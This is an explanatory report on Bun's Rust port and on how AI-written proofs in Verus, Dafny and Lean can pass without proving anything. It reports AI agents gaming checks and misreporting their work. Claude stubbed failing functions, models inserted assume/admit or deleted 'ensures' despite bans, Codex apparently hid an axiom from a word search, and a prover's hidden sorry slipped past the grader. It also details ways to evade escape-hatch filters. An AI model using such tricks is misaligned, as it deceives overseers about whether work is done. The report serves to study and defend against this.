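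The team ported the code to get Rust's checks. *TWiR quote of the week* reproduces a passage from the rewrite plan in which the team counted 75 past bugs that would not have compiled in a language with a borrow checker and automatic cleanup. But Sumner wanted the Rust code to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig so that the team could still maintain it, and he left much of the work of reducing `unsafe` until after the release of version 1.4. Zig code passes pointers around freely, so a close translation has to use raw pointers in many of the same places.

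The porting guide that Gergely quotes in *The Pulse* told the agents to copy a needed value into a local variable when the borrow checker objected, and not to use raw pointers, as in the example above, just to silence it. But when Sumner asked for all the crates to compile, Claude took other shortcuts. It replaced functions that had errors with stubs and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours. This rule suits unsafe blocks less well, because a correct safety argument sometimes needs a paragraph.

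### Counting the blocks

On May 21, 2026, a week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit of the port, labelled "AI generated", that listed 13,365 unsafe blocks. The total came from a single text-search command that anyone can rerun. Two-thirds of the blocks were due to performance, patterns carried over from Zig, or the boundary with foreign code such as C and C++ libraries.

According to the audit, about 9,300 unsafe blocks could become safe code, including most of those inherited from Zig. About 4,000 would have to stay, including most calls to foreign code. A block counts as fixed only if safe code can no longer cause undefined behaviour in a release build, so adding a check that runs only in debug builds doesn't qualify, and neither does adding a wrapper that just hides the assumption.

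The total is more reliable than the classification of the blocks. Two classifiers independently judged the blocks in the four largest of 15 patterns, and an adjudicator read the code to settle their disagreements. The figures for the other 11 patterns are estimates. The 9,300 figure is therefore a forecast of how many blocks a clean-up could remove, and some may prove harder to remove than the audit suggests.

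The audit also compares Bun with other Rust runtimes by unsafe uses per thousand lines. Crates that only connect Rust to a C++ engine have the most, and runtimes with their own engine in Rust have the fewest. Bun keeps its connecting code and its runtime together, while Deno, a competitor, puts the connecting code in a separate package and writes much of its runtime in TypeScript. The ranking therefore partly reflects how each project divides its code.

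The count changed little over the next seven weeks. On July 8, Sumner put it at about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, or roughly 17 per thousand lines. The drop from 13,365 could be due to rounding or a different way of counting. Counts depend heavily on the search pattern. A forum thread, *AI and Rust triggers*, repeats a count of 10,428 from around the time of the merge, which came from a search for `unsafe` followed by a space and an opening brace. Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on August 20 (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), so the July figure predates the reduction that Sumner had planned for after the release.

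### Old risks and new ones

The best defence of the 13,365 unsafe blocks is that the danger was already in the Zig code. Zig has no `unsafe` keyword, so reviewers of the old code had no markers to search for. In the Rust version, about 27,000 of 780,000 lines are inside unsafe blocks, and 78% of the blocks are a single line, such as one call into a C library.

The checks that stay on have also proved useful. Bun's Zig code contained an off-by-one error in an array index, and its Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks. The agents copied the error into Rust, where a bounds check stopped the program before it could write past the end of the array. This is limited evidence for Rust's checks, because a placeholder value in the port had made the error reachable, and Zig's safer build mode would also have stopped the program. Prisma, a company that ran the port in production, found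 that the port behaved better than the stable release the company had been testing, but said the unsafe code still needed auditing.

The port could be less safe than the original, because Rust has rules that Zig lacks, and a faithful translation of working Zig can break them. In Rust, nothing else may touch a value while a `&mut` reference to it is in use, and the compiler optimises on that basis. Zig has no such rule for ordinary pointers. For example, a method might call JavaScript that changes the method's object by another route. The Zig method then reads the new value, but if the Rust method holds a `&mut` reference to the object, the compiler may reuse the value it read before the call.

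This happened in the port. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis that also relied on AI agents, describes the team's internal search for such faults. The team started with 277 suspicious places and confirmed faults in 23 by reading the machine code. One of the 23 was still unfixed two days after the merge. Another 46 places broke the rule, but the current compiler happened to translate them harmlessly. A later version might not. The team also changed its code generator so that most methods called from JavaScript no longer make the promise. It deleted the internal reports from the project just before the merge.

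Passing tests is weak evidence that code like this is sound. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and is scathing about Bun's engineering, but the objection is good. "Unreviewed" is an overstatement, because two agents reviewed each change and Sumner read much of the code himself, although michaellady found no approving human review on the pull request.

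Those reviewers caught bugs that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the code asked a C library to close a pipe, which the library does a moment later. Rust freed the pipe's memory at the end of the block, leaving the library with a pointer to memory that it would then have freed a second time. The excerpt Sumner shows has no `unsafe` keyword. The audit found the same kind of problem elsewhere. The first of its eight proposed steps is to fix safe functions that are "wrong today", a step that would not change the count.

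Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* treats the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the rewrite did not deliver the promised memory safety. The count can't establish whether it did, because thousands of the blocks are unavoidable calls to foreign code, and a single unsound function can do more harm than all of them. A team could also cut the count sharply without making the program any safer, by moving one risky operation into a helper function and calling that function everywhere.

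Later checks found more faults. A security audit soon after the merge produced 36 reachable findings, according to michaellady, and the team dropped three automatically applied fixes, one of which had introduced a use of freed memory. By July, Claude had done 11 rounds of security review on Bun, and part of Bun's code ran under Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour while a program runs. Miri checks only the paths that the tests run, so a clean result doesn't prove that a function is sound for every caller.

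### Unsafe code in translation benchmarks

Researchers who translate C into Rust face the same choice between a close copy and safe code. C2Rust, the most widely used rule-based translator, produces output that *ORBIT* (2026) describes as "saturated with unsafe blocks". The way real C programs share pointers limits how much of this output can be cleaned up afterwards. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) presents Reboot, which takes the opposite approach to Bun's. Its agents rebuild a program feature by feature and may restructure the code however Rust's ownership rules require.

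Several of these projects measure unsafe code but don't ban it. *ENCRUST* (2026) counts raw pointer declarations, uses of raw pointers, unsafe lines, unsafe casts and unsafe calls, and reports them with the share of tests passed. If its model, GPT-4o, fails five times to produce a safer version of a function, the system keeps the original unsafe one. EvoC2Rust, an earlier system in the comparison, omits functions it can't translate. Missing functions contain no unsafe code, so EvoC2Rust could look safer on the five counts because it delivered less of the program. The counts therefore need to be read with the test score, for the same reason that Wynter's checker needed to report deleted files.

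In *LLM4C2Rust* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo cut the unsafe lines in one program, `split`, from 114 to 1. o3-mini often added `forbid(unsafe_code)` to its output, but the researchers judged it less reliable for this work. The setting makes the compiler reject any remaining unsafe block. It doesn't make the code safe, so it helps only if the program then compiles and still does its job.

No published study seems to measure how limiting unsafe code changes an agent's results. A direct test would run the same agent on the same programs with and without `forbid(unsafe_code)`, then compare the two runs on tests passed and functions left out. It would also have to look for unsafe code that the agent moved into another crate, where the setting doesn't apply.

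## Unproved assumptions in Verus and Dafny

No tool checks the argument in a safety comment on an unsafe block, but program verifiers let programmers write such arguments in a form that a tool can check. Programmers can use them to prove, for example, that an index stays within its array's bounds or that a sorting function sorts correctly.

Much of the research on AI-written proofs about programs uses the Dafny or Verus verifier. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, while Verus adds specifications and proofs to ordinary Rust.

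### From specification to verdict

In both tools, a function's specification consists mainly of a precondition, which the caller must make true before calling the function, and a postcondition, which the function must make true by the time it returns. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an operating system's memory management code. The function takes the width of an address in bits and returns the largest address of that width. Its precondition is that the width is between 32 and 52, and its postcondition is that the result is less than 2⁵². Verus must prove that the body meets the postcondition whenever the precondition holds, and that every caller passes a width in the permitted range. When it checks a caller, it relies on the postcondition without rechecking the function's body.

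To discharge an obligation, the verifier uses a solver called Z3 to look for values that fit all the facts available at that point in the program but make the claim being checked false. If no such values exist, the claim follows from those facts. If Z3 finds some, or stops without an answer, the verifier reports an error. A true claim can therefore fail, and the programmer then has to add hints, such as intermediate facts or calls to lemmas (smaller results with their own proofs), until the solver succeeds.

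Loops need a special kind of hint, because the solver can't step through a loop an unknown number of times. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. This Verus function tests whether every number in a list is below a threshold:

```rust
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
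{
    for i in 0..l.len()
        invariant
            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> l[j] < t,
    {
        if l[i] >= t {
            return false;
        }
    }
    true
}
```

The word `ensures` introduces the postcondition, which is that the result is true exactly when every element is less than `t`. The invariant is that every element the loop has already checked is less than `t`. This holds trivially before the first pass, when no elements have been checked. Each pass either finds an element that is at least `t` and returns `false`, or extends the invariant to one more element. When the loop ends, `i` has reached the length of the list, so the invariant covers the whole list and `true` is correct.

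Finding the right hints can be expensive. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed more than one run of Verus for 97% of the tasks it solved. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 and then gave up, explaining that the solver could not connect the facts, although an escape hatch would have let it assume the connection in one line.

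### Assuming the answer

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a pipeline that generated 6.9 million verified Rust programs to train a small model to write Verus proofs. The paper prints one model's attempt at `below_threshold`. The model wrote no loop invariant and ended the function like this:

```rust
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
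    true
```

`assume(P)` adds P to K without proof. Here P is exactly what the postcondition requires when the function returns `true`, so K already contains the claim that Z3 would otherwise have to prove.

The code in this example is correct, but Verus would also accept an incorrect version as long as the `assume` was there. If `>=` were mistyped as `>`, the function would return `true` for a list containing only 5 and a threshold of 5, although 5 is not below 5. With the invariant in place of the `assume`, Verus would report an error because the loop would no longer preserve the invariant.

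An assumption can have this effect without resembling the goal. `assume(false)` settles every later obligation on the path, because no values can then make K true, so Z3 never finds a counterexample. A less obvious contradiction has the same effect, such as assuming `x > 5` just after the code sets `x` to 3.

Dafny, like Verus, still reports zero errors when a program contains an unproved assumption. *DafnyBench* (2024), an early benchmark, shows the results for several versions of one Dafny program. Dafny reports "3 verified, 0 errors" for both the properly proved version and the one that contains `assume false`. The benchmark scores the version with `assume false` as a failure, along with any program that uses `{:verify false}`, which turns off checking for part of the program.

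| Construct | Verifier | What the verifier accepts without proof |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` | Both | The stated fact, from that line on |
| `admit()` | Verus | The current goal, whatever it is |
| `external_body` | Verus | The function's postcondition, whatever its body does |
| `axiom fn` | Verus | The lemma's conclusion |
| `{:axiom}` | Dafny | The conclusion of a lemma that has no proof; on an `assume`, it marks the assumption as deliberate |
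| `{:verify false}` | Dafny | The body of the method or lemma, while callers still rely on its postcondition |

The constructs that apply to a whole function are the easiest to overlook, because callers use only the postcondition. Strelbytska and colleagues give this example:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
proof fn any_fact()
    ensures false
{}
```

Any proof that calls `any_fact()` gains the fact `false` and can then prove anything. The call looks like an ordinary use of a lemma to a reviewer who reads only the calling function. A less suggestive name would make it even harder to notice.

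People also use these constructs as placeholders. In Atmosphere, a verified operating system still under development, Yang and colleagues found 17 functions whose human authors had written much of the proof and filled the remaining gaps with one or two `assume` statements. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these partial proofs, but proved only six of the functions from scratch. The partial proofs were therefore useful even though they did not yet verify the functions.

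### Changing the task

A model can also make a proof trivial without any escape hatch, by changing what it has to prove. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, this was the most common way in which models cheated during the project. In one case, the task was to prove that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below some bound is finite and has that many members:

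```rust
proof fn nat_set_size(s: Set<nat>, bound: nat)
    requires
        forall|i: nat| (0 <= i < bound <==> s.contains(i)),
    ensures
        s.finite(),
        s.len() == bound,
```

The model deleted the word `ensures`. The last two lines then became part of the list under `requires`, so they changed from claims the lemma must prove into conditions its callers must meet. The lemma had nothing left to prove, and Verus accepted it. A search for `assume` or `admit` would have found nothing.

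VeruSyn detects changes to a program's specifications by comparing them with the originals. It parses the original program and the model's version into syntax trees and looks up every original function by name in the new version. If a function is missing, it rejects the program. Otherwise it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each function's specification. The hash of a single word or symbol comes from its text, and the hash of a larger piece combines its grammatical type with the hashes of its parts. Moving a line from `ensures` to `requires` changes the tree and therefore the hash.

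As printed, the algorithm hashes only the specification of each function, which could leave two gaps. First, a postcondition such as "the list is valid" often depends on a definition elsewhere, and a model could redefine "valid" as always true without changing the postcondition. Second, a model could change the executable code. In another of the paper's examples, a model added an endless loop just before a function's return statement. A postcondition applies only when a function returns, so a function that never returns meets every postcondition. Verus now prevents this by requiring each loop to have a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks on every pass. An attribute can turn this requirement off, so a filter now has to check for that attribute too.

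### Two checks in TLA-Verus

Strelbytska and colleagues accept a proof only if it passes two mechanical checks in addition to Verus. One is a structural comparison that uses lynette, a tool from an earlier Verus project, and covers more than the algorithm printed in the VeruSyn paper. After lynette strips out the proof annotations, function signatures, preconditions, postconditions, the bodies of definitions used in specifications, and executable code must be identical to the original. The model may add lemmas and definitions but may not delete anything. The comparison would catch the missing `ensures`, the redefined "valid" and the endless loop.

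The structural comparison ignores the contents of proofs so that the model can prove a lemma in any way. It would therefore accept `proof { admit(); }`, so a second check rejects any *net-new* escape hatch, meaning one that is in the submitted file but not in the file the model received. On its own, this second check would accept the version of `nat_set_size` with no postcondition, because deleting a word adds no escape hatch.

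The rule has to apply only to escape hatches that the model adds, because a total ban would reject honest work. The task files in VeruSAGE-Bench mark every function as trusted except the one the model has to prove, so they contain many escape hatches before the model starts. Some of the lemmas they supply are axioms that no proof could replace.

But a net-new rule fails if the task itself contains a placeholder such as `assume(false)`, because a model could leave it in place and the check would find nothing new. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses such placeholders in tasks that give models a formal specification and ask for both the code and the proof. It avoids the problem by replacing each placeholder with the model's text and searching that text for any escape hatch, new or old. Strelbytska and colleagues instead leave the proof obligation open,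 so each task fails with exactly one error until the model supplies a proof.

Finding a net-new escape hatch is harder than searching for its name, because Rust lets programmers rename things:

```rust
use vstd::pervasive::admit as shh;
macro_rules! m { () => { assume(false) } }
```

After these lines, a proof can call `shh()` or `m!()`. A check that looks for calls to `admit` misses `shh()`. A plain text search would find `admit` in the import line, but it would also flag comments and unrelated names. A check that parses the code may miss the `assume(false)` inside the macro, because the macro's body is only a sequence of symbols until the compiler expands it. The TLA-Verus checks flag both the renamed import and the macro, and they ignore comments. Inspecting the program after the compiler has expanded macros and resolved names would be more robust, since `shh()` and `admit()` are the same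 function by then.

Filters can also reject valid proofs. Verus has to prove `assert(false)`, like any other assertion, before using it, although *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* lists it among the statements that Verus accepts without proof. Proofs by contradiction often contain `assert(false)` at the point where the contradiction appears. One of Sonnet 4.5's valid proofs in *VeruSAGE-Bench* has such a line, and a filter that treated every new `assert(false)` as cheating would reject that proof. Yang and colleagues report that the cheat checker in one of their own agents sometimes rejected correct proofs, though they don't give the causes.

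### Filters and published counts

Other projects combine these defences differently. AlphaVerus, a 2024 system that translated Dafny programs into Verus, already paired fixed rules with a second model that filtered the output. More recent projects differ mainly in how much of the file they let the model change and whether they report a check's rejections back to it.

| Project | Protection for the task | Treatment of escape hatches | Published count |
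|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The agent can edit freely, but a checker reports illegal changes | The same checker reports them, and the agent can run it before finishing | Cheating on 2% to 14% of tasks without the checker, under 1.5% with it |
| Bursuc and colleagues | The model fills marked gaps and can't edit the specification | A search of the model's text, with any error returned for another try | None |
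| *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* | A comparison of specification hashes | A search for added assumptions | None |
| Strelbytska and colleagues | A structural comparison; on their own tasks, the model returns only the proof | A search for net-new escape hatches | Task edits in 5% of final failed attempts on an older benchmark and at most 1% on their own; none for escape hatches |

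Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how often models cheat without access to a cheat checker. Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. On 849 tasks, that would be about 119, 59 and 17 cases. In the main experiment, the instructions explicitly banned `assume`, `admit`, new axioms and changes to the specification. If the run without the checker kept those instructions, which Yang and colleagues don't say, then models broke a direct rule at these rates. With the checker available, every model's rate fell below 1.5%, and the remaining cases tended to be tasks where the model could not find a proof.

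A benchmark that relied on Verus alone could have overstated Sonnet 4's success rate by up to 14 percentage points, but GPT-5's by only 2. In the main results, Sonnet 4 scored 64% and GPT-5 scored 50%, so unfiltered scores could have almost doubled the apparent gap between them.

It's less clear whether the checker led models to find real proofs instead of cheating, or only to fail without cheating. Yang and colleagues also ran the models with neither the checker nor the local copy of Verus's standard library. With both, GPT-5 proved 26% more tasks, Sonnet 4 24% more and Sonnet 4.5 9% more. The library probably accounts for much of this gain, because models used it to find lemmas and learn the syntax, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

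The TLA-Verus figures need more care because they cover only tasks that a model failed in all three of its runs. Strelbytska and colleagues classified the last attempt of each of these runs. In 5% of the 1,065 failed runs on VerusBench, an older set of 150 short tasks, Verus accepted the file but the structural comparison rejected it because the model had changed the code or the specification. The share was much higher for two fairly capable models, GPT-5.6-terra (27% of its 66 failed runs) and Grok-4.5 (24% of its 21). Some of these edits may have been innocent, since the models had to return the whole file and may have tidied up a line in the process.

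The effect on a score could still be large. For GPT-5.6-terra, 27% of 66 runs is about 18, and these must come from between six and 18 different tasks. If the researchers had trusted Verus alone, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once would have risen from 85% to between 89% and 97%. These runs also ended as soon as Verus accepted the file, so the model had no chance to correct the edit. Yang and colleagues' agents, however, could run the checker and try again.

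Bursuc and colleagues' best combined results were 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. They don't report how many attempts their filter rejected, so the effect of cheating on those figures is unknown. They inspected five successful outputs by hand for each combination of language and task source, around 120 in all, and found no cheating that the filter had missed. That makes a high rate of undetected cheating unlikely, but it can't rule out a rate of 1% or 2%. They had also prepared for a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one gap and closes it in a later one so that the specification in between becomes part of the comment, but no model tried it.

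Even a 1% cheating rate would matter when a benchmark allows many attempts. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* counts a task as solved if any of up to 600 attempts succeeds, on the grounds that Verus does not accept incorrect proofs. That is true only after cheating attempts are filtered out. If a model cheated independently in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and more than 99% in 600. Without filtering, the benchmark would then record nearly every task as solved.

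VeruSyn trains a model on programs that Verus has accepted, then uses that model to generate the next batch. The researchers warn that without a filter, the model would cheat more and more. They found that smaller models were especially prone to cheating, but published no rates.

### When the statement is false

Both TLA-Verus checks assume that the task is possible. If a lemma is false, an agent can satisfy Verus only by using an escape hatch or changing the lemma. The checks rightly reject escape hatches, but they may also block a legitimate correction to the lemma. In one Atmosphere file, ten of 13 lemmas had no proof yet. Sonnet 4.5 reported that five lemmas needed to be restated, and human experts agreed in all five cases. Under one of these lemmas, removing the first element of a sequence always leaves a sequence that doesn't contain the removed value, which is false for [1, 1]. After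 several failed proofs, the model found the counterexample and proposed requiring that the sequence have no duplicates. A strict structural comparison would have rejected this correction as an edit to the task.

Strelbytska and colleagues therefore let the proving agent declare a property false instead of proving it. The agent can use this option to avoid difficult proofs, so a second model reviews each claim. The programs that decide whether to approve the work run under a separate account, so the prover can't approve its own work. In one case, the task was to prove that a protocol for coordinating several computers never has two leaders at once in the same term. The prover declared this false and described a ten-step sequence that ended with two leaders. The reviewer rejected the claim because the protocol did not allow the first step.

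The prover proved the property on its next try. The proof was easy because an error in the protocol's description prevented any computer from becoming a leader when there was more than one computer. The theorem was true and the proof used no escape hatch, but it gave no assurance about a working version of the protocol.

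## Sorry, added axioms and native evaluation in Lean

Verus and Dafny trust a solver's answer about whether a claim follows. Lean instead requires an explicit proof that its kernel checks step by step. Lean's three main escape hatches bypass this requirement by adding axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof.

### From source text to the kernel

A Lean proof starts as source text, usually a series of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split this into cases". Lean then *elaborates* the text, filling in everything left implicit and running the tactics. The result is a proof term, a single expression that records every step of the argument. The kernel then checks that the term proves the stated theorem.

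A bug in a tactic usually does little harm because the kernel rejects the faulty term it produces. But the kernel can have bugs too, and Openwall (2026) describes one that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, with no `sorry` or added axioms. An agent doesn't need a kernel bug to get a false theorem accepted, though, because the kernel accepts axioms without proof.

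Authors can also define their own tactics, notation and commands, and Lean runs that code during elaboration, so checking an agent's proof can mean running the agent's code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that such code can perform arbitrary actions on the computer. The manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead or to exploit the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

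Lean has three standard axioms, which the manual calls benign:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. Together with the other two, it gives the usual rule that every statement is either true or false.

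Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including through its lemmas. Any axiom on the list other than Lean's three standard ones (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`) comes from an escape hatch.

### A sorry in a lemma

Suppose an agent has to prove a theorem and splits off one step as a lemma:

```lean
theorem double_le_square (n : Nat) : 2 * n ≤ n * n := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 2 * 1 ≤ 1 * 1 :=
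  double_le_square 1
```

The main result is that 2 is at most 1. Lean accepts it because it follows from the lemma that doubling a number never gives more than squaring it, which is false for 1. Lean turns the `sorry` in the lemma's proof into `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove any statement. `admit` does the same.

When a main result depends on a lemma whose proof contains `sorry`, Lean prints a warning for the lemma but not for the main result, whose own proof is complete. According to the manual, the main result still gets the double blue tick that editors use to mark a proved theorem. If the lemma is in another file, a reviewer who opens only the file with the main result won't see the warning. The build succeeds unless the project treats warnings as errors.

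*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this when collecting 500 theorems from Lean projects that verify software. It required every reference proof, and every lemma the proof depended on, directly or indirectly, to be free of `sorry` and `admit`.

In a draft, this `sorry` would be a legitimate placeholder if the agent later returned to the lemma. The agent would then soon find the counterexample and could repair the lemma by requiring `n` to be at least 2, but the main result would no longer follow.

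Benchmarks also use `sorry` to set tasks. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns textbook exercises in applied mathematics into 778 Lean files with 1,000 `sorry` placeholders. Compiling a file before the placeholders are filled shows that its statements are well formed before anyone tries to prove them. A model solves a file only if it fills every placeholder and the whole file verifies.

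### An axiom that states the hard step

A declared axiom gives the same freedom as `sorry`, but without the warning. Suppose the task is to prove that two positive seventh powers never add up to a seventh power:

```lean
axiom fermat (n x y z : Nat) (hn : 2 < n) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n

theorem no_sevenths (x y z : Nat) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) :
    x ^ 7 + y ^ 7 ≠ z ^ 7 :=
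  fermat 7 x y z (by decide) hx hy
```

The axiom is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, so the agent's theorem is true and its proof is a correct deduction. But if the assignment was to prove the seventh-power case, which Gabriel Lamé did in 1839, the agent has skipped the work by assuming a far harder theorem and setting `n` to 7.

A small mistake in an axiom can introduce a contradiction. If the agent left out the condition `2 < n`, the axiom would also cover `n = 1` and imply that 1 + 1 is not 2. Since Lean can prove that 1 + 1 is 2, any statement would then be provable in that file, and Lean would give no error or warning.

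Some projects need axioms. Rute (2025), a machine-learning researcher who writes about checking AI proofs, accepts that a proof might isolate an important earlier result as an axiom if it is too hard to verify in Lean. But he thinks every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. An author can often make the result a hypothesis of the theorem instead. The theorem then reads "if Fermat's Last Theorem holds, then ...", so readers can see what it depends on. An agent that has to prove a fixed statement can't do this, because adding a hypothesis changes the task.

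### Native evaluation

Lean can settle some statements by calculation, such as whether a certain number is prime. The `decide` tactic has Lean's kernel check the calculation, which is slow for large ones. `native_decide` compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. This can be much faster, but the proof then also relies on the compiler being correct.

Native evaluation also requires trusting some parts of the library. Programmers can give a function a faster replacement, which compiled code uses while the kernel keeps using the original definition. Lean doesn't require a proof that the two agree. If the definition gives 0 and the replacement gives 1, native evaluation can prove that the value is 1 while the kernel proves that it is 0, which is a contradiction. This risk is small with a well-tested library, but an agent that can write its own replacement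 could create such a mismatch on purpose.

The manual describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers. It warns about using native evaluation directly, but even that can be harmless. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) found `native_decide` in 11 of the published solutions from another prover, Kimina-Prover, to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly competition-style problems. One of these solutions used it only to count the members of a small set. The count is probably right, but whoever runs a benchmark still has to decide whether to accept a step that the kernel never checked.

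Native evaluation appears differently in a proof's list of axioms depending on the version of Lean. Up to version 4.28, every use relied on one shared axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so readers couldn't tell from the list whether a proof used compiled code for one small sum or for the whole argument. Since version 4.29, each computation has had its own axiom, with `_native` in the name. Version 4.35 removed the old machinery. A filter that looks only for `Lean.trustCompiler` therefore misses native evaluation in newer proofs. Permitting only the three standard axioms works in every version.

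### Banned words

The easiest defence is to forbid the hatches by name. The ban can go in the prompt, as in Yang and colleagues' Verus experiments, but Lean will still accept a file that breaks it. Many benchmarks therefore also search the submission for banned words. Long and colleagues tested two agents, M2F and Aristotle, on 200 of their files and rejected any project that contained signs of a fake proof, such as `sorry`, `sorryAx`, `admit`, `axiom` or an unresolved `exact?`, a command that asks Lean to search for a proof. The project also had to compile on the researchers' own machine and keep the original statements and definitions. Under these rules, M2F solved 143 of the files and Aristotle solved 125.

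A word search works only if every escape hatch has a fixed spelling, and in Lean some don't. The last column below shows the result of searching one submitted file for `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom` and `native_decide`.

| What the proof uses | Extra axiom it depends on | Result of the word search |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` or `admit` | `sorryAx` | Found |
| An `apply?` that finds no complete proof | `sorryAx` | Missed |
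| A lemma in another file that contains `sorry` | `sorryAx` | Missed |
| An ordinary `axiom` declaration | The declared axiom | Found |
| An axiom added by code that runs during elaboration | The added axiom | Can be missed |
| `native_decide` | A native-evaluation axiom | Found |
| `decide +native` or `bv_decide` | A native-evaluation axiom | Missed |

A longer list would catch more of these but also reject more honest work. For example, the word "axiom" is common in comments about mathematics and is contained in `#print axioms`, the command that lists a theorem's axioms.

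Restricting what the model can edit helps against some of these escape hatches. In VeriSoftBench, the model writes only a block of tactics, which the evaluation inserts into the original file. The model then can't simply declare an axiom above the theorem. But a tactic block can still contain `sorry`, use native evaluation or run its own code, so the grader has to check more than whether the file compiles.

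*Zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026), posted on the Lean forum in February, described a stricter set-up that tested models on 297 formal statements of mathematical problems listed as unsolved. The set-up banned 19 words, treated warnings as errors and listed the axioms behind each proof. The last two checks cover most of what the word list misses. For example, a `sorry` in a lemma triggers a warning, and the list of axioms includes `sorryAx` for any theorem that uses that lemma.

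Forum members still objected to the name "zero-trust", because a Lean file can appear to prove a theorem without proving it. For example, it can redefine a symbol in the statement, which requires no banned word or extra axiom. They recommended Comparator, a tool that compares a submission with a trusted copy of the task. Hatfield agreed that the name didn't fit the first version and planned to add Comparator to the second. Gemini 3 Flash has the benchmark's only success so far, but it proved a trivial bound that was already in the literature and had been wrongly labelled an open problem.

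### The FormalQualBench case

During that discussion, one member said they knew of no language model that had used such tricks to cheat on a benchmark. A possible example came three months later from FormalQualBench, a Math Inc. benchmark that asks agents to prove theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. According to a reposted account from May 2026, Math Inc. saw OpenAI's coding agent Codex introduce an axiom in a form that a text search missed. FormalQualBench's page doesn't mention the incident, so the evidence is second-hand.

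The behavior the account describes is certainly possible. Lean can run a file's own code during elaboration, and that code can add declarations that don't appear as ordinary declarations in the source text. It can also assemble a forbidden word from harmless pieces. The renamed imports and macros that hide an `admit` in Verus work in a similar way, but Lean gives authors more freedom because the code can be any program, so no finite list of forbidden words can cover every program that adds an axiom.

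A theorem can use the added axiom only if the axiom reaches the kernel, and by then it has a name and a statement, however the agent wrote it in the source. The benchmark's page therefore tells users to check all proofs with Comparator and permits only the three standard axioms. This rule would reject the axiom without anyone working out how the agent added it. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization also requires every solution to pass Comparator.

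The incident doesn't show what the agent intended. The agent may have met a ban on the word `axiom` and looked for another way to write one, which would be evading a rule it knew about. Or it may have copied a pattern from a library that generates declarations automatically. Applying Luo and colleagues' test for a violation would require the record of the agent's actions to distinguish these cases. In either case, the theorem would depend on something the agent assumed but was supposed to prove.

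### How a 2025 prover hid a sorry

The evidence for an earlier case is much better. In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models trained to write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes how they were trained by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

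On PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition, the small model solved 23 when it wrote proofs directly and only 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning first had helped on the other benchmarks. The small model also solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which raised their combined total from 49 to 62. The paper called this "skill discovery" and noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number.

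Forum members had doubts within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread about the release, one member pointed out that both of the small model's printed proofs relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. If it finds nothing that finishes the proof, it prints suggestions and leaves a `sorry`.

Lean should have warned about that `sorry`, but a bug in version 4.9, which DeepSeek used, let a failed `apply?` suppress every later warning and error in the same proof. `Cardinal.toNat` caused an error about the level of a type, which would normally have stopped the proof. With the error suppressed, Lean dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. One member showed that a two-step "proof" of `False` went through the same way, without an error message.

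The kernel did not malfunction, since it never received these proofs. The fault lay in the grader, which accepted a proof when Lean reported no problems. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a summary for DeepSeek's team, notes that having Lean list the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

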